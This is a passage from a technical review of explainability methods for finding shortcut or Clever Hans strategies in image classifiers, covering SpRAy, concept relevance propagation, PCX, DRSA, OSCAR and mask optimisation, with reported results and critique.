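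This is because a backdoor image labelled "airplane" may show a frog or a truck, so the patch is the only thing that supports the label, and it has to outweigh everything that supports "frog". Such images also differ greatly from the rest of their class. A photo of a real airplane with a patch has wings and sky like the others, and the network could label it correctly without the patch. The direction of greatest variation among airplane images is then probably unrelated to the patch.

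This explains why a search for outliers is a poor way to find Clever Hans strategies, but it doesn't show that SpRAy would have found the patch, because Anders and colleagues did not run SpRAy on these networks. They also don't report checking whether the Clever Hans network relied on the patch. Both networks were weak. On clean images, the Clever Hans network had an accuracy of 49.1% and the backdoor network 46.6%.

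### Checking the ranking of ImageNet classes

ImageNet has no planted artefacts, so Anders and colleagues tested the ranking by $\tau$ against their own judgement. They looked through the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and decided whether each contained a likely Clever Hans artefact. They then measured how well $\tau$ separated the classes with a likely artefact from those without in each of the three sets.

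The AUROC was high for the top 20 classes but close to chance for the random classes and the bottom 20. Anders and colleagues attribute the near-chance results to the small number of artefacts in those classes. They conclude that a high score is an excellent sign of a problem.

This is less certain than the fact that a low score doesn't rule out a problem. An AUROC within the top 20 classes measures how well the score ranks those classes, not how many of them have an artefact. The people who judged the classes had also developed the score, and they judged from the content of the images, which doesn't establish that the network relies on the artefact. The result for the random classes matters most in practice, because it suggests that $\tau$ helps users choose which classes to inspect first but gives little guidance once they have worked through the top of the list.

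Even within a high-scoring class, the most separated cluster may be harmless. For the class "swimming trunks", Anders and colleagues divided the maps from an intermediate layer into 32 clusters. The two clusters that contributed most to the score contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The confounder was in the third cluster, where every picture showed a man's bare upper body.

They also pasted several of the artefacts onto every validation image from 100 classes and measured the accuracy of networks fine-tuned on the ordinary pictures. The cutting pattern from the class "jigsaw puzzle" made accuracy collapse. The watermark from the garbage trucks barely lowered it, although its cluster had stood far apart from the other maps, and the small Latin-letter watermark from the cartons had only a weak effect. As with the digit 1, a feature can separate the maps clearly without being strong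 enough to override other evidence.

### A harder test with very small groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under much less favourable conditions. Their main aim was to compare methods for correcting classifiers that rely on a confounder. Most of these methods need group labels, which record both the class of an image and whether it contains the confounder. Such labels rarely exist in practice, so Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by clustering attribution maps, and compared the result with the true labels. They used five datasets:

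- Squares consists of artificial pictures of a small red square. The class depends on the brightness of the square, and the confounder is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling consists of photographs of celebrities, who are either smiling or not. The confounder is the opacity of a watermark in the bottom right corner.
- CelebA Blond uses the same collection, with hair colour as the class and gender as the confounder.
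- Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The confounder is a colour cast, pink at one hospital and more purple at another.
- Follicles consists of microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The confounder is their size, which correlates with the stage without any intervention by the researchers.

For each of the first four datasets, they selected 800 training and 200 validation images in two ways. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class had one value of the confounder and 98% in the other class had the opposite value. Each class therefore had a minority group of 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, only one class had such a minority group, and the other was split evenly. Follicles was too small for this, so they used all 1,507 of its images.

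They trained one network for each of these nine settings and confirmed that it relied on the confounder. The network for symmetric Squares, for example, classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but only 51.1% of a test set with four equally sized groups, and 1.8% of the images in the worst group.

The table compares this reliance with how well the clustering worked. Low accuracy in the worst group indicates strong reliance on the confounder. The other columns are calculated from the group sizes and percentages that Delzer and Bender report, with training and validation images counted together. The table gives two numbers where both classes had a minority group.

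| Setting | Accuracy in worst group | Minority images found | Other images wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 10 of 10; 9 of 10 | 0; 2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 6 of 10; 7 of 10 | 24; 5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | no usable labels | |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | no usable labels | |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | no usable labels | |
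| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 8 of 10 in one class; no labels for the other | 3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 9 of 10 | 2 |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70 of 125; 92 of 114 | 22; 53 |

Delzer and Bender judged the labels too poor to use in four of the nine settings: asymmetric Smiling, both versions of Blond and symmetric Camelyon17. (One sentence in their paper names the symmetric version of Smiling instead, but they report results for that version and have no label quality to report for the asymmetric one.)

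These numbers are closer to a best case than to what a user could expect, because Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for and drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps. Of the four standard clustering algorithms, only DBSCAN produced usable groups, and only occasionally. The others may have failed because the groups differed so much in size.

### What made a confounder hard to find

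Clustering did not work best when the confounder was small and always in the same place. The watermark in Smiling was always in the same corner, and the networks relied on it heavily, but clustering found it badly or not at all. Clustering did better on Squares, where the confounder covers almost the whole picture, and on the coloured digits, which varied in shape from image to image.

The watermark result surprised Delzer and Bender, since Lapuschkin and colleagues had demonstrated SpRAy with a source tag. But that tag was either present or absent, whereas every photograph in Smiling had the watermark and only its opacity varied. The relevance could therefore be in the same corner of every map, differing only in strength and sign. Opacity is also continuous, so nearly identical watermarks just below and just above the 50% threshold belong to different groups. Follicles had the same difficulty,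 with many images close to the boundary between small and large. Continuity can't be the whole explanation, however, because the background brightness in Squares was continuous too.

Gender was harder still, because a network could recognise it from a beard, make-up, the hairstyle or the shape of the chin, and each of these puts relevance in a different place. If a class has only 10 blond men, their maps may have little in common. The networks for Blond also relied on the confounder less than most of the others did, so their maps contained less evidence of it.

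Clustering does worse when groups are small, but size is not the only factor. In asymmetric Camelyon17, clustering found 9 of the 10 cancer images from the rarer hospital. The images of healthy tissue were split evenly between the hospitals, yet clustering got only about two thirds of the labels right, compared with half for guessing. Delzer and Bender suggest that success depends on whether the maps within a group resemble one another and differ from the maps outside it. How clear the maps look to a person mattered less. Readable heatmaps often led to useless clusters on CelebA, while rather poor-looking ones worked well on Squares.

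The choice of layer affected the results more than any other setting. For Squares, maps from an intermediate layer separated the groups better than maps from near the output, but for most of the other datasets the last layers worked best. Anders and colleagues had similarly found on ImageNet that the border around the mountain bikes was most distinct at the input and the bare upper bodies at an intermediate layer. Simple features seem to separate earlier in a network than complex ones, but this is of limited help in choosing a layer when the confounder is still unknown.

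In some of the apparent failures, clustering may have found a real strategy other than the planted one. In symmetric Camelyon17, the maps separated according to whether a black bar covered part of the image. By chance, the bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the network could have learned to use it. In Blond, the maps often grouped by background colour, which may also have correlated with hair colour in such a small sample. These clusters count as misses in a test with a planted confounder. Delzer and Bender did not investigate whether the networks relied on the bar or the background, and had no labels for either.

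### Using the clusters to correct a classifier

Delzer and Bender also ran four correction methods twice, once with the true group labels and once with SpRAy's labels. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups it gets wrong. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use the labels to find a direction in the network's activations that represents the confounder. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

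If the labels from SpRAy are good, networks corrected with them should do about as well as networks corrected with the true labels. The table gives the accuracy on test images, averaged first over the four groups and then over the four methods.

| Setting | Before correction | True labels | Labels from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 82.2% | 78.1% |
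| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.6% | 74.2% |

For Follicles and Camelyon17, most of the improvement disappeared. Accuracy also fell for asymmetric Squares, by 4 points on average and by 9 points for P-ClArC, even though at least 98% of the labels in every group were right, so wrong labels may not explain the losses. Delzer and Bender chose the final version of each network by its accuracy on the validation set, where a minority group had only two images in every setting except Follicles. With so few images, chance alone can produce differences of several points.

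Wrong labels can do damage at this stage, as they did in Symmetric Smiling. With RR-ClArC, accuracy was 68.7% with the true labels and 57.0% with the labels from SpRAy. One of the 20 best candidates trained with the SpRAy labels would have done about as well on the test images as the network corrected with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to the choice of a worse one.

Delzer and Bender write that they know of no broadly suitable way to obtain group labels other than SpRAy and labelling by hand. *ExMap* (2024) reports more encouraging results with a related procedure, which clusters heatmaps to produce substitute labels for the validation data and passes these to existing correction methods. On several benchmark datasets, including some with more than one shortcut, the procedure did better than other methods that use few or no group labels, and came closer to the results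 with true labels.

The two findings are compatible, since Delzer and Bender deliberately made their minority groups tiny. Correction can also succeed with quite inaccurate labels. P-ClArC improved the network in all five settings that used labels from SpRAy, including symmetric Smiling, where 24 of the 30 images in one supposed minority group did not belong to it. A person trying to work out what those 30 images had in common would have had a much harder time.

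## Clustering internal features or comparisons with reference models

The heatmaps in a SpRAy cluster show where the relevance lies in each picture but not what the network recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap is brightest on the bird's head, around a black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the network used their colour, their shape or both.

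To avoid this problem, some researchers attribute the decision to features inside the network and cluster those features. Others train additional networks and check which networks' heatmaps resemble the classifier's.

### Following the relevance of one channel

A convolutional layer, the main building block of many image networks, slides a set of small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records where its pattern occurs and how strongly. LRP calculates a relevance for every channel as it works backward to the pixels, but the final heatmap adds these contributions together.

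Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps them apart. It runs LRP back to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and then continues to the pixels. For channel $c$, the relevance that neuron $j$ in that layer passes to neuron $i$ below it is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j$$

This is the basic LRP rule with an extra factor $\delta_{jc}$, which is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. It produces a heatmap for one channel, and the heatmap's pixels sum to that channel's contribution to the class score.

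To find out what the channel responds to, the user looks at the images in which it contributed most to a class. Older methods show the images in which a channel was most active, but a channel can be very active without affecting the answer. For the flicker, the most relevant channel responded to a dotted texture on the bird's body, and others responded to red spots and black eyes on the head. All the examples for the red-spot channel were red, which suggests that colour mattered. Descriptions such as "red spots" are a person's interpretation of the examples.

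Achtibat and colleagues also examined a picture of a safe with a watermark across the middle. Several channels had high relevance at the watermark. The images that activated these channels most showed white strokes of many kinds, while the images in which the channels contributed most showed written characters. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and found that these channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive.

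They then searched for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers had similar watermarks. But the network also used the channel to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would remove legitimate evidence along with the watermark. A channel can therefore serve several decision strategies, and a strategy can also involve many channels.

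To test whether these explanations help people, a user study asked participants whether a thick black border around an image had influenced a classifier's prediction. One of the two classifiers in the study had learned to use the border. With CRP, participants were right in 89% of cases where the border had influenced the prediction and 73% of cases where it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%, and with Integrated Gradients they were 54% and 50%, about the same as guessing. Yet participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, and those who saw CRP found their explanations the least clear. All participants knew about the border, so the study measured how well people can confirm a suspected strategy rather than find an unknown one.

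### Clustering channel relevances into prototypes

CRP explains one image at a time, and a layer can have hundreds of channels. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use the channel relevances to summarise a whole class. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), describes each training image by a list of numbers $\nu$, with one relevance value per channel. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists for each class $k$:

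$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each component of the mixture is a bell-shaped cloud of points with centre $\mu_i^k$ and spread $\Sigma_i^k$. Its weight $\lambda_i^k$ is its share of the class. Dreyer and colleagues interpret each component as a strategy and call its centre a prototype. Because the centre rarely coincides with a real image, they show the user the nearest training image.

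The mixture also scores new predictions. A low $p^k(\nu)$ means that the network used its channels in an unusual way for class $k$. The difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which channels contributed more or less than in the prototype. In one picture of a flamingo, for example, the water channel contributed more than usual and the red channel less.

Unlike SpRAy, PCX can match the same object in different places, because its list of channel relevances doesn't record location. This is a disadvantage when location matters. SpRAy picked out the padded aeroplane pictures by the relevance along their edges, but PCX might not distinguish a smooth blue border from any other patch of sky.

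Clustering relevances works better than clustering activations, at least for telling related classes apart. Dreyer and colleagues took groups of eight related animal classes, computed eight prototypes for each group and tested how often they could assign a new image to the right prototype. With relevances from LRP, they assigned 56%, 67% and 71% of images correctly in three networks. With activations, the best results were 28%, 42% and 36%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This is indirect evidence that relevances are better for finding strategies, because the test was to separate species rather than strategies within one class.

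On ImageNet, the most characteristic feature of the prototype for "carton" was the Chinese-character watermark that Anders and colleagues had also found. A separate group of outliers were cartons with cats in them, and features of the cats raised the network's confidence in "carton". Other prototypes showed labelling mistakes, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat", and backgrounds or objects that often accompany a class, such as tennis balls with dogs.

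A prediction can score as ordinary even when the decision behind it is unsound. Many training images of cartons have the watermark, so PCX would count a new prediction based on it as ordinary. In another case, the network labelled a blurred picture from an unrelated dataset "Windsor tie". PCX classed the prediction as ordinary because many training pictures of ties were blurred, and the network had learned to associate blur with the class. A person has to inspect the prototypes before the scores are useful for checking new images.

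The user also has to choose the number of components, and fitting them takes a lot of data. For a layer with 512 channels, describing the spread of a single component takes more than 130,000 distinct values, while an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there are few data points, which is a particular problem for rare strategies.

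### Cars in a flood

Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, applied PCX to drone pictures of a flood. One of their networks was an object detector, which draws a box around each car it finds. They fitted four components to the channel relevances of the training predictions. The resulting prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry cars made up 11% of the training samples, and their channel relevances were almost the opposite of the average for cars. They interpret this as a problem with the quality of the data and suggest warning the user whenever a new prediction falls into this group.

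In one validation image, the detector mistook a window in a roof for a white car. The channel for the side windows of white vehicles contributed far more than in the nearest prototype, and PCX flagged the prediction as an outlier. A single example doesn't show how many errors PCX would miss or how many correct detections it would flag.

The division by colour may also depend on the layer used. Heydari and colleagues took the relevances for cars from the first block of the network, and a later layer might have grouped the cars by shape or surroundings.

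### Paths through activation clusters

PCX normally uses one layer at a time. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) uses several. It runs k-means on the activations at each chosen layer and records which cluster each image falls into. An image that falls into cluster 1 at the first chosen layer and clusters 0, 0 and 2 at the next three has the path 1→0→0→2. Images with the same path have similar activations at every chosen layer, so a person can inspect them together.

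To test this, they trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs and gave 90% of the images a coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network's accuracy was 96.5% on test images with the same pattern and 54% on images with randomly coloured patches, so it had clearly learned to use the patch. They then clustered four layers, with two clusters in each of the first three and three in the last. Almost all of the 10,000 images followed one of three paths:

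| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | assorted colours |

The last row is the most informative. The first two paths could reflect either the animals or the patch colours, since the two usually go together. But when the patch had some other colour, cats and dogs ended up on the same path.

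Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measured how much information the paths retain about the decision. On a task with five hair colours, a separate model given only an image's path predicted the network's answer 90% of the time. Adding noise to the images left 96% of the cluster assignments unchanged.

However, the paths are based on activations, which show what a network has detected but not what it uses. The network in the patch experiment did use the patches, so the result doesn't show whether the paths would also separate by colour in a network that detected the patches but ignored them.

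Activations and relevances can differ greatly. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that all responded to buttons on laptops and remote controls. Channels for round buttons counted as evidence for "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the reverse. The channels' activations on the same picture were partly similar, so clustering activations could have hidden a distinction that the network relied on.

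### Learning directions that separate the relevance

A network may spread one feature over several channels, so that no single channel represents it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which looks for combinations of channels instead. DRSA learns a small number of subspaces, which are sets of directions in activation space, and divides the relevance among them.

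Let $a$ be the list of activations at one location and $c$ a second list that contains the relevance of each channel divided by its activation. The relevance of subspace $k$ is

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

where the columns of the matrix $U_k$ are the directions of that subspace. All the directions are at right angles to each other and together cover the whole space, so the relevances of the subspaces add up to the original total.

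For the neuron in the earlier LRP example, $a = (2, 1)$ and $c = (3, -2)$, and the two inputs received relevances of 6 and −2. Along the diagonal directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the relevances are instead $\frac{3}{\sqrt 2} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} = 1.5$ and $\frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \times \frac{5}{\sqrt 2} = 2.5$. The total is still 4.

Since any such set of directions preserves the total, DRSA needs a criterion for choosing one. It considers only positive relevance and combines two averages. The average across images gives more weight to large values, which favours a subspace that is very relevant in a few images over one that is slightly relevant in all of them. The average across subspaces gives more weight to small values, which discourages concentrating all the relevance in one subspace. For example, this average is 4 for two subspaces with relevances of 4 and 4, but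 2 for relevances of 8 and 0. DRSA starts with random directions and adjusts them step by step to increase the combined score.

For the class "basketball", four subspaces corresponded roughly to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Chormai and colleagues tested whether such parts are distinct by covering the patches most relevant to each subspace and measuring how quickly the class score fell, so a lower average score is better. In one test on 50 ImageNet classes, DRSA averaged 2.81, compared with 4.07 for random subspaces and 3.20 for a version that used activations alone. In a newer network, the activation-only version did as well as DRSA.

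### DRSA and SpRAy on the carton watermark

Chormai and colleagues also compared DRSA directly with SpRAy, using VGG16, as Anders and colleagues had. They learned four subspaces from training images of cartons, and heatmaps showed that one of these picked out the watermark characters. They then labelled 100 other carton images by hand and found the watermark in 42. The relevance of the chosen subspace distinguished these from the other 58 with an AUROC of 0.909.

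For SpRAy, ordinary LRP heatmaps were computed, relevance was summed in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, negative values were removed, and the results were grouped into four clusters. Each of the 100 images was scored by its distance to a cluster centre. The best of the four clusters reached an AUROC of 0.842.

This comparison probably understates what SpRAy can do. Chormai and colleagues replaced spectral clustering with k-means because they considered it more robust and could use its distances as scores. They also fixed the number of clusters at four to match the number of subspaces, so they did not use the eigengap. The typical images of two of the four clusters all had the watermark. If the watermarked images were split between two clusters, a score based on the distance to either centre would miss some of them, but a person looking at the clusters would have noticed both.

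The sample was also small, with 42 images in one group and 58 in the other. Each AUROC therefore has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04, so chance could explain much of the difference. However, the watermark usually appears in the middle of the picture, which suits SpRAy. Chormai and colleagues expect DRSA to have a larger advantage when a confounder's position varies between images.

They also used the subspace to correct the network. They pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the images from four classes that the network tends to confuse with cartons, which lowered the network's accuracy on those four classes and cartons from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's unusually high relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but requires making those images. The correction is better evidence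 than the AUROC that the subspace captured something the network used, because the AUROC only measures how well the subspace detects the watermark.

### Comparing a classifier with reference models

None of these methods would easily find a confounder that a person can't recognise. Networks can determine a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, for example, but a doctor looking at a heatmap may not know which patterns reveal it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, therefore compare the classifier's heatmaps with those of other networks. Their method, OSCAR, involves three models:

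- the audited model, which may use a shortcut
- a balanced model, which learns the same task from data where the suspected attribute is about equally common in each class
- an attribute model, which learns to predict the suspected attribute itself

If a hair-colour classifier relies on gender, its heatmaps should resemble those of a gender classifier. But some resemblance is inevitable, because the heatmaps of any portrait classifier will highlight the person. OSCAR uses the balanced model to account for this.

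It divides every attribution map into a grid, averages the attribution in each cell and ranks the cells from most to least important. Ranking removes differences in scale between networks. The median rank of each cell over all test images gives one profile per model. OSCAR then calculates the partial correlation between the audited model ($T$) and the attribute model ($A$), controlling for the balanced model ($B$):

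$$\rho_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\, r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{TA}$ is the ordinary correlation between the profiles of $T$ and $A$, and likewise for the other pairs. Suppose $r_{TA}$ is 0.6. If $T$ and $A$ each have a correlation of 0.7 with the balanced model, their partial correlation is only about 0.22, so most of their resemblance is common to all three models. If those correlations with the balanced model are 0.3 instead, the partial correlation is about 0.56.

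OSCAR can also show how much each cell contributes to the partial correlation between $T$ and $A$. It predicts the ranks of $T$ and $A$ from those of $B$, standardises the prediction errors and multiplies the two errors for each cell. The partial correlation is the sum of these products divided by one less than the number of cells, so each product reflects that cell's contribution. A product is also positive when both models rank a cell lower than predicted, so a high contribution does not always mean that the cell is important to the model.

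Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three tasks: hair colour in portraits, with gender as the attribute, and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, both with sex as the attribute. Of the 10,000 portraits used to train the audited model, only 50 showed a blond man or a non-blond woman. The partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97 for portraits, between 0.76 and 0.92 for X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans.

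They then weakened the link in the training data by adding more exceptions. The partial correlation fell, becoming negative for portraits and moving towards zero for X-rays. This is a useful check, because if the correlation had stayed high, it would have been measuring something other than the shortcut. A simple classifier could still determine gender from the balanced model's internal features about as well as from the audited model's, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.98. Both models therefore contained the information, but this did not show how much either relied on it.

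The contribution maps for portraits highlighted the lower part of the face. When the researchers reduced the influence of the highlighted regions inside one network and increased that of regions it shared with the balanced model, its accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 21% to 75%. Maps with shuffled values gave no such improvement. In a second network, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 17% to 38%. For X-rays, the corresponding accuracy barely changed.

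### Grouping the contribution maps

Like an average heatmap, OSCAR's single map for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears only in some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) calculates the contributions for each image separately. Each image gets a shortcut map, based on the agreement between the audited and attribute models, and a task map, based on the agreement between the audited and balanced models. Each map includes only the positive contributions, after controlling for the third model.

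The method joins the two maps for each image into one list of numbers and looks for recurring patterns in these lists. K-means assigns each image to one group. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes each image as a mixture of patterns, so an image can belong partly to several groups. The method usually uses eight groups.

They tested this on five datasets with deliberately unbalanced training data: portraits, chest X-rays, birds on land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), tissue samples (Camelyon17) and skin lesions from two image collections (ISIC2019). For each, they used a ResNet (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another.

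In an audit, the groups should help a person find the images that the classifier gets wrong. The researchers calculated each group's error rate on half the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The table shows the percentage of errors that were in the riskiest 20% of images. Random selection would find 20% of errors. The table also shows the result for a simpler ranking that ignores the groups and uses only how poorly the audited model's map agrees with the balanced model's.

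| Dataset | NMF groups, transformer | NMF groups, ResNet | Poor agreement, transformer | Poor agreement, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 63.5 | 59.3 | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 57.1 | 40.2 | 60.8 | 43.0 |
| Waterbirds | 48.1 | 73.8 | 46.2 | 79.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 43.4 | 46.2 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| ISIC2019 | 40.2 | 31.5 | 44.2 | 34.5 |

The groups did much better than random selection, but the simpler ranking beat them in nine of ten cases. Agreement with the attribute model alone found only 17% to 37% of the errors. This suggests that the audit works mainly by detecting when the classifier differs from the balanced model. Each map explains its own model's label, so when the audited model is wrong and the balanced model is right, the two maps explain different labels. Comparing the two models' labels might reveal many of the same errors.

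An auditor can still learn things from the groups that a ranking cannot show, such as where the evidence lies and which people it affects. In one group of portraits, nine of the ten most typical images showed men, eight showed blond hair and nine were misclassified. SpRAy had failed on the same confounder in Delzer and Bender's test, though that test had much smaller minority groups and no attribute model to guide the search.

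### What happened when the regions were hidden

Achara and colleagues checked the maps by hiding 32 of the 256 cells in a 16 × 16 grid. They hid the cells with the highest shortcut contribution, those with the highest task contribution, or a random selection. The table gives the results for maps based on the groups, in percentage points. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of class and attribute.

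| Dataset and network | Accuracy, shortcut cells hidden | Accuracy, random cells hidden | Accuracy, task cells hidden | Gap, shortcut cells hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, ResNet | −0.7 | −2.4 | −10.5 | +1.2 |
| Portraits, transformer | −0.8 | −1.8 | −12.5 | +4.4 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet | +0.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −5.9 |
| Chest X-rays, transformer | +1.1 | −6.5 | −11.3 | −7.3 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet | +1.3 | −8.7 | −26.5 | +1.7 |
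| Waterbirds, transformer | +1.1 | −2.6 | −18.5 | +0.9 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | −4.1 | −5.9 | −6.2 | +9.7 |
| Camelyon17, transformer | −3.5 | −3.6 | −5.1 | +7.9 |
| ISIC2019, ResNet | −0.3 | −3.6 | −2.5 | +2.2 |
| ISIC2019, transformer | +0.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −3.7 |

Hiding the task cells usually did the most damage, which is good evidence that the task maps identify regions the networks need. The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. Hiding a shortcut should narrow the gap, but it did so in only three of ten cases. In one of these, the ResNet for chest X-rays, hiding random cells narrowed the gap by almost as much. Hiding shortcut cells reduced accuracy less than hiding random cells did, but the comparison is uneven because the random selection could include important task cells, which the shortcut selection largely avoided.

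Hiding part of an image is a crude test, since the result looks unlike anything in the training data and a patch can't cover a colour cast or a difference in staining. Adjusting features inside the network gave more consistent results. When Achara and colleagues reduced the shortcut regions and strengthened the task regions together, maps based on groups narrowed the gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. They did better than a single map for the whole dataset every time, which is the clearest evidence that grouping helps.

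### The cost of the comparison

OSCAR and the grouping method can only test an attribute that someone already suspects. They also require two additional trained models and labels for that attribute, and they assume the images are roughly aligned. The balanced model needs enough examples of every combination, which may be hard to find. For portraits, the researchers wanted 2,500 images of each combination but had only 1,374 blond men for training.

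Balancing doesn't always remove the shortcut either. On Camelyon17, the balanced ResNet still had a gap of 28 points, compared with 40 for the audited one. If both models use the same shortcut, controlling for the balanced model removes part of the signal the comparison is supposed to detect. Retraining the balanced model can also change the outcome. For one Camelyon17 classifier, the share of errors among the riskiest 20% of images fell from 54% to an average of 39%, although the group maps hardly changed.

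When an auditor has no particular attribute in mind, Achara and colleagues suggest starting with slice discovery, a family of methods that search for groups of images that the classifier gets wrong unusually often. The auditor could then look for attributes that the images in a group share and test them one at a time.

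## Finding the deciding region with a mask optimised under a loss

Achara and colleagues used their maps to choose which parts of an image to hide, then measured the effect on the classifier. A program can also search for the deciding part directly, without a suspected attribute or any reference models. It hides as much of the image as it can without changing the classifier's answer, or as little as it can to change that answer. The result is a mask, an array with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it.

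Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, call the two versions of this search the preservation game and the deletion game. The two games can give different results. In the photograph with two tags, either of which is enough for "horse", the preservation game needs to keep only one tag, but the deletion game has to hide both.

### How the search works

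Something has to replace the hidden pixels. This replacement is called the fill, and it can be a plain colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the image or part of another image. With image $x$, mask $m$ and fill $r$, the masked image is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0.3 therefore mixes 30% of the original pixel with 70% of the fill.

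The program runs the classifier on the masked image and calculates a loss, a single number that is low when the mask is good. It then works out how a small change in each mask value would change the loss, and moves every value a little in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks, but here the classifier stays fixed and only the mask changes. Fong and Vedaldi repeated the step 300 times for each image.

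### What the terms of the loss do

A general loss for the preservation game, with the terms that the main methods use, is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\ln p_y(\tilde{x}) + \lambda_1 A(m) + \lambda_2 V(m) + \lambda_3 B(m) + \lambda_4 E(m) + \lambda_5 K(m) + \lambda_6 H(m)$$

Here $p_y(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to its original label $y$ for the masked image. Each $\lambda$ is a weight the user chooses, and most methods leave out some of the terms.

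**Class preservation**, $-\ln p_y(\tilde{x})$, is 0 when the probability is 1, about 0.11 when it is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. If the loss contained only the area penalty, which this term counteracts, the best mask would hide the whole image.

**Area**, $A(m)$, is the average mask value. Without this term, little in the loss pushes the mask to hide any of the image. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) reports that a mask optimised using only terms that match the classifier's responses to the original image kept nearly all of the picture.

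**Smoothness** usually means a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values:

$$V(m) = \sum_{u \sim v} |m_u - m_v|$$

The sum runs over all pairs of pixels $u$ and $v$ that lie side by side or one above the other. A square of 10 × 10 kept pixels has a total variation of 40, the length of its border. A hundred isolated pixels have the same area but a total variation of 400. Without this term, masks tend to break up into specks that a person can't interpret.

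**Binarisation**, $B(m)$, is the sum of $m_u(1 - m_u)$ over all pixels $u$. It is zero only if every mask value is 0 or 1. A mask with the value 0.3 everywhere has the same area, and so the same area penalty, as one that keeps 30% of the pixels. With a black fill, the uniform mask just dims the picture, so the classifier may well still recognise it even though the mask doesn't single out any region.

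The **entropy** term is $E(m) = \sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability the classifier gives class $k$ when shown only the part of the image that the mask hides. The term is lowest when all classes are equally likely, so it penalises a mask that hides useful evidence. In the photograph with two tags, it favours a mask that keeps both.

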